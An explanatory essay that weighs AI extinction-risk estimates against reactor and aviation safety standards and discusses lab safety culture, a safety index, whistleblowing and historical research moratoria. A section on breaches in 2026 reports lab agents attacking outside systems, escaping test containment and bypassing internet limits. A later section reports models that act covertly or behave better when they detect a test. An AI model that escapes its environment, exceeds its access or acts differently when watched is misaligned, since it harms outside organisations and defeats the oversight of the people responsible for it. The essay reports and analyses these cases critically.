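An estimate of the risk from AI can be too rough to guide a government and still be damning when it comes from an AI developer. Hubinger thinks the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade is more than 10 per cent, and he admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Many critics conclude that nobody should let such people build one. Their argument has four steps.

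1. Governments do not let engineers open a bridge or start a reactor until the engineers have shown that it is very unlikely to kill people.
2. AI developers say their product has something like a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone.
3. Nothing about AI justifies a laxer standard.
4. Governments should therefore not let the developers build it.

In December 2025, Stuart Russell asked AI companies to prove that they could cut the yearly risk of losing control to one in 100 million, which he said was in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. He complained that they instead admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three. A 10 per cent risk over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, a million times Russell's limit. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* compares the risk to a lift that falls one time in ten, which nobody would enter.

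Hardly anyone disputes that unsafe AI experiments should stop. Even Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who called Amodei's worries a "distraction", said that if AI experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

The second step is a loose account of what developers say. Hubinger's figure covers AI from every company, and his worry is superintelligence; he considers the models now on sale a low risk. The argument is therefore a reason to stop developers from building superintelligence, but not to withdraw today's chatbots. An executive could also reply that his company accounts for only a small part of the danger. Even a tenth of Hubinger's figure, though, would be about one in a thousand a year, 100,000 times Russell's limit.

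Even if every step is sound, the argument shows only that developers have not proved they can build superintelligence safely. They might prove it later, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think developers can't do so with the methods they now use to make AI models.

### Trained, not designed

A chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is titled "Grown, Not Crafted". An engineer who designs a bridge chooses each beam for a reason and can tell an inspector what it is for. She knows from measurements how much load the steel can bear, calculates how much it will have to bear, and adds a safety margin.

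Nobody designs a language model in that sense. Developers write a fairly short program that sets up a network with billions of weights and gives them random values. The network takes in some text and predicts the next word. Suppose it gives the right word a probability of 20 per cent. The program calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have increased that probability, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. Next time the probability might be 20.1 per cent. The program repeats this over trillions of words, and later training rewards the model for answers that people or other programs rate highly.

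Developers choose the training text, the rewards and the size of the network, but not the value of any weight. Researchers have begun to trace what some groups of weights do, but nobody can inspect a large model's weights and predict how it will behave in a new situation.

Developers therefore have to test the finished model, and they need a great many tests to rule out a rare failure. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes N independent tests is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/N, so after 3,000 clean tests a developer can be fairly confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 times. Showing that it fails less than once in 100 million times would take 300 million clean tests. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and a model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave better in the tests.

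Makers can sometimes vouch for something they don't understand. Surgeons used general anaesthetics for well over a century without knowing exactly how they worked, and regulators approve drugs because patients in trials got better. But a drug trial exposes a limited number of volunteers, and doctors can stop it at the first sign of harm. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that no such trial is possible for superintelligence. They argue that tests on an AI too weak to overpower people may reveal little about one that could, and that people would not survive to correct a mistake with the stronger system. Their conclusion depends on how much developers can learn from weaker models, which Russell and LeCun also disagree about.

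Yudkowsky and Soares also don't think more capable developers would solve the problem. On their site, If Anyone Builds It, they recall telling Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei against his push to build ever larger models. They gave this advice before any of the three had worked at OpenAI, so they weren't responding to mistakes made there.

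### What regulators demand of reactors and aircraft

In 1986 America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a safety goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. In practice, the commission's staff want damage to a reactor's core to be expected less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000 years.

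Regulators want each type of failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this limit on past accident records, in which airliners had a serious accident about once in a million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one in 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided that rate equally among them.

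| Event | Limit or estimate |
|---|---|
| Core damage at an American reactor | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Large early release from an American reactor | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| One type of catastrophic failure in an airliner | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
| Loss of control of AI, Russell's proposed limit | 1 in 100 million per year |
| Extinction from AI, Hubinger's estimate | More than 1 in 100 per year, averaged over a decade |

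Russell's limit is a thousand times stricter than the American target for a large release of radioactive material, so his comparison with nuclear reactors is loose. But a stricter limit is reasonable for an accident that would kill everyone rather than only people near one plant.

The comparison is also weaker because engineers calculate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, which an inspector can check, while Hubinger's number is a personal judgement. If a cooling pump fails one time in 100 and its backup does too, both fail together one time in 10,000, as long as nothing can disable both at once. The calculations can still be badly wrong. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami it caused then flooded most of the backup generators. That accident, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl wrecked five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years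 worldwide, or one every 4,000.

AI developers can't really defend themselves by saying that nobody can calculate the risk from AI. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor has to show that it meets the safety standard, and it would not get a licence by saying the same about a meltdown.

The comparison between AI and aviation also depends on how aviation became safe. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and the United States did not start licensing aircraft until the 1920s. As Tom's Hardware points out, engineers in both industries learned from disasters that killed thousands of people. Early aviators could learn that way because a crash killed only the people on board and perhaps a few on the ground. If Hubinger is right about the danger, AI developers can't wait for an accident to learn what the rules should be.

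Anthropic's own proposals put the burden of proof on the government. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that the company had been circulating. The government could halt a model's training only by convincing a court that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and the order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin thinks it is unclear whether a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year would be enough. He is campaigning for more pressure on AI companies, and the draft may change, but under this version a developer could say what Hubinger says and keep training.

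### The breaches of 2026

The labs' record of containing their own agents is better evidence of how competent they are than anyone's estimate of extinction risk. OpenAI's agents began the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

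OpenAI admitted responsibility within days. It also invited two non-profits to investigate: METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that people can't trust. They published their findings on 26 August, six weeks after the attack. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but SMARTmania reports that the roughly 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

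Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Some of the break-ins happened as far back as April. Anthropic blamed mistakes in how the tests were set up. Harmful code from one of the models had run on 15 systems. The public learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened, because Anthropic was slow either to notice it or to disclose it. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

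On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and reported the incident within five days, along with earlier cases in which its agents had probed American government websites. Agents at Meta and Google also reached outside systems without permission during the year. OpenAI notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

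The full number of incidents may be much larger. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands. That total includes failed attempts in internal tests, so it isn't a count of break-ins. A more useful figure in the same article is Anthropic's disclosure that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs. In 100 independent runs at that rate, the chance of at least one attempt would be 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78 per cent. A company that runs thousands of agents therefore needs safeguards that work nearly every time.

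According to Nolan, executives at both companies say that safety and ability do not conflict, because more powerful models mostly follow their users' intentions better. They accept that such a model can do more harm when it does go wrong. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does ten times as much harm each time, the expected harm is five times as high, and it rises further if customers trust the model with more of their work.

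Keeping a test inside its test environment is ordinary computer security and must be far easier than aligning a superintelligence, yet OpenAI and Anthropic failed at it with models they knew were good at hacking. These breaches don't show that aligning a superintelligence is impossible. In one respect they are encouraging, because a more careful company could have prevented many of them without any advance in alignment.

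### Safety culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI because he thought the company was not careful enough, as he explained on 3 October in an Atlantic essay called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had overseen its safety reports on 12 model launches and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to judge how dangerous a model is. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes Robinson's remark that in three and a half years, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience of "making airplanes fly safely or nuclear reactors run without melting down". Robinson wants labs to operate like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

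Robinson's subject is what people who study industrial accidents would call safety culture, an organisation's habits of reporting, investigating and acting on hazards, even at commercial cost. The term became common after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Robinson blames OpenAI's failures on its confidence and its habit of rushing from launch to launch, expecting to fix problems as they appear. He thinks its policy of iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures".

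OpenAI told The Indian Express that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down (*OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and trying to catch bad behaviour earlier in training (Mint, *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*).

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, regrets having helped to popularise iterative deployment. He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objects when they release products with known flaws, which speeds up sales but teaches them nothing. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the policy had been a "massive success". He wrote that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this from iterative deployment. roon may be right about the early models,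 but his defence doesn't apply to products released with known flaws.

Some readers were more cynical, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports calls for everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. That would help readers judge Robinson's motives. But his most specific claim can be checked whatever his motives, because OpenAI could rebut it by naming any nuclear or aviation safety engineers it employs. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct".

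Such engineers could help to prevent another Hugging Face incident, but Robinson doesn't think they could solve alignment. He told the podcaster Ezra Klein that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering one, because "we don't know how" to solve it. He wants new science before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. thezvi goes further and says that even the culture Robinson asks for would not be enough for superintelligence. He thinks Anthropic has a better culture than OpenAI, but that Anthropic's staff also underestimate the difficulty.

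Complaints like Robinson's go back at least to March 2024, when Time's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* described similar worries among staff. Palisade Research collected more in the video interviews it published on frominside.ai in September 2026. Some interviewees say that labs celebrate people who build things more than people who urge caution. Safety staff are over-represented in the interviews, and they might be especially quick to feel undervalued. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her too, because the lab pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduces the risks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight.

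Developers can reply that a good safety culture requires admitting to hazards. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, usually without being punished for honest errors. An airline whose pilots file many reports may be safer than one whose pilots file none. By that standard, OpenAI and Anthropic deserve credit for publishing risk reports and disclosing embarrassing breaches, and Hubinger deserves some for saying that there is no plan.

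But pilots' reports make flying safer because airlines and regulators act on them. Robinson oversaw a dozen safety reports and still concluded that OpenAI was not careful enough. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite a safety report that Robinson mainly wrote and that thezvi describes as "screaming that things are horribly wrong".

Staff also have to feel safe reporting problems. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Achiam did not think safety researchers should be free to reveal technical secrets, but he wanted to know what kind of information justified such a damaging step. Any company might have dismissed them for leaking commercial secrets, but if they were trying to expose a danger, their colleagues will be less likely to report the next one.

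### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators, which range from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Institute staff gathered public documents up to 3 June and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is an average, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

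| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Existential safety, which covers plans and research for keeping control of future systems, received the worst grades. The reviewers called the companies' efforts "entirely inadequate". They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the labs' voluntary safety system is eroding before governments have replaced it.

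The operators in a nuclear plant's control room can shut down the reactor without asking the chief executive. At OpenAI, leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and the institute recommends in its index that they lose that power. Another of its recommendations concerns Google DeepMind, where it is unclear who could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

Mistral, a French company that publishes its models for anyone to download, objected that the index does not suit its way of working, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, finds it troubling that the company with the best grade also faces questions about whether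 the US military used its technology in an attack that killed about 120 children at a school in Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the technology.

The institute also campaigns, and it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Russell, one of the seven reviewers, signed that letter, and David Krueger, another reviewer, initiated the one-sentence statement on extinction that year. Companies earn credit on one indicator for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and on another for answering the institute's own questionnaire. A panel with fewer people who fear extinction might have graded existential safety more generously, but it could hardly have overlooked that Mistral and DeepSeek had published no safety framework.

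The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it, and that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture. OpenAI's ranking shows how much these limits can matter. The company ranked first for risk assessment, partly because it tests its models for so many dangers. About five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, one of those tests led to the attack on Hugging Face.

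### Can developers fix what they find?

Developers succeed at some alignment work. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They taught two models, o3 and o4-mini, written rules against acting covertly and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. Across a range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

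That is a thirtyfold improvement, and the researchers tested the models in situations unlike those used in training. But they also found that the models sometimes recognised they were being tested, and that this made them behave better, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, about five of 1,200 agents would still act covertly.

Anthropic published a more ambitious result in August 2026. It assigned ten failures to automated researchers, which are AI systems that do alignment research, and reported that they had mitigated all ten. If other laboratories can replicate this, it is good evidence for the plan Marks described, in which today's AI helps align its successors. However, Anthropic was reporting on its own work, and mitigating a failure means reducing it, not necessarily eliminating it.

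Both studies began with known failures and suggest that developers are getting better at correcting them. Yudkowsky and Soares are more afraid of a failure that nobody notices until the model is too powerful to correct. Robinson, who is much less worried about extinction, also wants proof that models will make safe choices "when we aren't looking", and a list of corrected failures can't provide it.

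## What should researchers do if they fear their own work?

David Robinson left OpenAI because he thought it was careless, while Neel Nanda stays at Google DeepMind because he thinks his work there makes AI less dangerous. Physicists and biologists who feared their own research had to make the same choice. Some left, some protested from inside, and in two fields researchers agreed to stop, at least for a while.

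### The atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Germany would get one first. The *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, describes a conversation in March 1944 in which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave. Intelligence officers produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the project's secrets. He refuted it easily, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving.

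In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Rotblat's colleagues could not learn his reasons, so his departure had no visible effect, and the project tested a bomb less than seven months later. He did far more afterwards, when he helped to set up the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

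Rotblat also tried to find out why other scientists who had joined because they feared Germany stayed. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. He believed that most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it.

His own decision was unusually clear because his reason for building the bomb had disappeared. An AI researcher who works at a frontier lab out of fear of a less careful rival can't expect to learn that every rival has given up.

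Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain nuclear fission, refused to join the Manhattan Project. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory protested from inside, writing to the government in June 1945 to argue against a surprise attack on Japan. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they accepted that earlier scientists could disclaim responsibility for how their discoveries were used, but thought the new danger was too great for that. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island, because they thought an attack without warning would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to prevent an arms race. If no agreement was possible, they argued, the United States should delay revealing the bomb, because the race would begin as soon as other countries knew that it worked.

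The committee advising President Truman reconsidered that month and stood by its decision to use the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, was on a scientific panel that told the committee it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the American government to take up atomic research, tried again in July with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which 69 others from the Chicago laboratory co-signed. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed terms of surrender and refused them. The Nuclear Museum, which publishes the text as *Szilard Petition*, says neither Truman nor his Secretary of War saw it before the attack on Hiroshima.

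The Chicago scientists were good forecasters. Franck and colleagues estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after their report. But their foresight made no difference, because they were working in secret and officials could ignore them. AI researchers have an advantage, since they can state their fears in public.

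Oppenheimer stayed on the bomb project until the war was over. His *Farewell, Los Alamos*, a speech from November 1945, lists the reasons people had given for joining. One was that developing the bomb in the United States had a better chance of leading to a reasonable outcome than developing it anywhere else, which is close to Anthropic's case for being at the frontier of AI. But he said the real reason was "an organic necessity", because "if you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing". He also suggested in the speech that an international commission should develop atomic energy and that nobody should make any more bombs.

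As a government adviser, Oppenheimer had the access that Rotblat had given up. In 1949 he and his fellow advisers opposed a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the work anyway, and in 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because of his opposition.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists once paused some of their own experiments for a short time. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, which they called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire a gene that caused cancer and then escape from the laboratory. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and a group of colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment, which *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes. One made bacteria resistant to antibiotics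 that their species did not already resist. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the work, issued official rules the following year. By Berg's account, scientists have since carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. He thinks the public trusted the biologists because they had raised the alarm about their own work and had let reporters watch the whole meeting. The biologists also avoided restrictive national legislation.

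Many critics of Asilomar dislike that last achievement. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* argues that the biologists reduced a large question to the part they knew best, how to keep dangerous organisms inside a laboratory. They kept biological weapons and ethics off the agenda, invited nobody from the developing world and did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms. People fought bitterly over genetically modified crops for decades afterwards. Senator Edward Kennedy said the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

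Berg replies that those uses were still far off, and that the organisers had three days to deal with an immediate question about safety. That is a fair defence of the agenda, but it doesn't address Kennedy's objection that the people who decided when to resume the experiments were the people who wanted to do them. The good safety record doesn't resolve this objection either, because the hazard turned out to be small. Nobody knows whether the biologists would have kept their moratorium if the hazard had been large and the research just as exciting.

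The public got involved later. *Asilomar Goes Underground* recounts how the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard, considered its own rules for the research in 1976. The following year, the journalist Jim Lehrer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking up, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*. Berg, who disliked the question, said speaking up had been right at the time.

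### Mirror life

The closest precedent for refusing to build something at all is recent and concerns mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images. All known organisms make their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. It could not evolve from existing life, but scientists might one day assemble one.

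In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in plants, animals and people. The scientists wanted funders to reject any attempt to create one unless strong evidence appeared that it would be safe.

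Most of them had at first doubted that the danger was serious, and some had wanted to build mirror bacteria themselves. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names Kate Adamala and Michael Kay among those who changed their minds. In the first half of 2025, two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They called for lasting policy as well, saying self-restraint was not enough because someone with bad intentions could still try to make the bacteria once the technology existed.

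Science Media Centre Spain's *More than thirty scientists warn in Science* quotes a commentator who complains that scientists create a problem, warn people about it and then offer to lead the solution. AI developers hear the same complaint. The mirror-life researchers have a better answer to it than the AI companies do, because they gave up the project they were warning about.

But the mirror-life researchers had much less to give up than AI developers do. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* mentions a $4 million American grant in 2019 to design and build mirror cells, a large sum in that field. Anthropic raised about 20,000 times as much when it sold shares in November 2026. Only a few scientists had the long-term goal of creating mirror life, so a few dozen signatures could cover most of the field. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employ more than 26,000 people, and their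 competitors would gladly hire any who left.

The mirror-life scientists were also at least ten years from success. Nobody had customers, and no country thought it was about to lose a race. Giving up a distant hope is easier than giving up a product already on sale, and the agreement has not yet been tested with somebody close to succeeding.

Stopping is also easier because the dangerous part of the research can easily be separated from the useful part. Individual mirror molecules may make good medicines and can't reproduce, so Adamala and colleagues want work on them to continue. They found few benefits from a whole mirror bacterium that people couldn't get in some other way. An AI company has no similar place to stop, because the model that might escape control is likely to be a better version of the one its customers already use.

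### Weizenbaum's reasons for not building

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued half a century ago that people should not build some computer systems even if they can. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it, and by psychiatrists who thought such programs might treat patients.

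In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum argued that researchers should refuse to put computers in roles that require respect, understanding or love, such as that of a therapist or a judge. He thought that a machine that had never lived a human life should not make the judgements these roles require, however accurate they were.

The other kind of project is likely to have irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, and it isn't the only way to meet any pressing human need. Mirror bacteria fit this description almost perfectly. Superintelligence fits the first half if its makers are right about the danger, but Amodei would deny that the second half applies, because he expects AI to cure diseases that might otherwise go uncured for decades.

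Weizenbaum's own example shows how hard the second half is to apply. He thought automatic speech recognition was expensive, hardly necessary and likely to help governments listen to telephone calls. Governments do use it for surveillance, but it also lets people who can't type write letters. John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, called the book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review. But Weizenbaum had a good answer to researchers who called a technology inevitable. He said this belief excuses everyone from responsibility and comes true partly because so many people act on it.

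### Exit and voice

An AI researcher who accepts Weizenbaum's argument may still wonder whether refusing would do any good. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit and voice give AI researchers five main choices.

| Choice | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
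|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and work on safety | Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind | Access to models that outsiders can't study | The work may also help the company to sell them |
| Stay and object | The Chicago scientists in 1945 | Managers hear from people they need | Managers can ignore them |
| Leave quietly | Rotblat in 1944 | The researcher stops contributing | Nobody learns why |
| Leave and speak | Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024 | The public learns what insiders think | The researcher loses access and perhaps money |
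| Refuse to join | Lise Meitner | The researcher never contributes | No inside knowledge or influence |

Hirschman noticed that when dissatisfied people leave, an organization can face less pressure to improve. When Nigeria's railways ran badly, the customers who cared most about good service, and were most likely to demand it, switched to lorries, so the railways received fewer complaints. An AI company might likewise face less pressure to improve if its most worried employees resigned.

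Staying has risks too. Hirschman wrote that officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who doubted the Vietnam War became licensed dissenters, whose colleagues expected their objections and did not have to act on them. He also pointed out that leaving an organisation does not protect someone from a harm it inflicts on everybody. As its conduct worsens, worried members feel more need to stay and prevent a disaster, even though they also have more reason to resign. A safety researcher could easily stay at a lab for this reason while it builds several increasingly dangerous models.

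### OpenAI's departures in 2024

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and spoke out about its approach to safety. He had helped lead its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. When Leike left in May 2024, he wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

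OpenAI dissolved the team within days, which suggests that his departure did nothing to protect the work he cared about, although others were leaving too. By the end of the month, he was doing similar research at Anthropic, so he had rejected one company's conduct rather than frontier AI itself. Moves like his put some pressure on employers to take safety seriously if they want to keep good researchers, but they also strengthen a competitor.

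Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI a month earlier because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. In an interview quoted by Digital Trends' *AI researchers warn of ‘human extinction’ threat without further oversight*, he said that OpenAI and other companies had accepted the "move fast and break things" approach. He later led *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might escape human control.

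He also revealed how OpenAI kept former staff quiet. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. If they refused, they risked losing their vested shares, which for many were worth far more than their salaries. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and bore Altman's signature.

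Less than a week after the first article, OpenAI released most former employees from their promises and said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares. In July Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". As Digital Trends reports, they argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. They wanted companies to do four things:

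- Stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
- Provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Support open criticism, as long as people protect trade secrets.
- Not punish employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

Four of the signers still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously, which was good evidence that they needed what they were asking for. The last demand was the most contentious, because it is much easier for a company to accept criticism than to let each employee decide when its secrets may go to a newspaper.

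### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations. They were little help to the signers in 2024, because building a dangerous AI model was generally legal. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly closed this gap. It protects employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no other law. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. Staff in California now have much of what the signers asked for in the letter's second demand.

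The law has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify. It also protects reports to state or federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or the public. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee, but only for reports of suspected lawbreaking. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law in 2025 that would protect reports about AI dangers more broadly.

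Anthropic's staff gained another protection when its shares began trading, because federal law forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report fraud against shareholders. A researcher who knew the company had lied to investors about a safeguard could rely on that law. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and can protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

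These rules might have helped the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, depending on what they disclosed and to whom, which OpenAI has not explained.

### Leaving and staying in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and planned to study poetry. His letter, which The New Indian Express quotes, says that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI is only one. He wrote that he had often seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", but he did not accuse Anthropic of any specific failure. A letter this general gives managers and regulators nothing definite to correct. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

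Alex Turner had a much more specific reason for leaving Google DeepMind. According to NDTV, he left after the company signed a Pentagon deal that permitted "killer drones". He objected to what people would do with an obedient machine, so better alignment would not have addressed his concern.

When Coxon resigned in September, many of his colleagues decided to pressure their employers from inside. The Irish Times reports that workers at the leading labs met in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and that some urged their executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety promises. She said people at AI companies might also be wondering whether to leave, but asked those who stayed to consider "how to use your leverage in staying".

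The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was unusually frank about why he would work at a company he feared. When he joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help shape Claude's character, he wrote that AI had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic might be responsible. He also thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined anyway because he believed he could do useful work there and that working at Anthropic was not wrong in itself.

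### Complicity

Critics of this position say that safety researchers help a dangerous company even if they don't mean to, because their presence reassures customers, regulators and new recruits, and their research may improve the product. In 2017 a group including Leike, Amodei and Paul Christiano published a way to train AI systems by asking people which behaviour they preferred, which the group saw partly as safety research. OpenAI later used a version of the method to make ChatGPT pleasant and useful, which helped start the race that safety researchers now want to slow.

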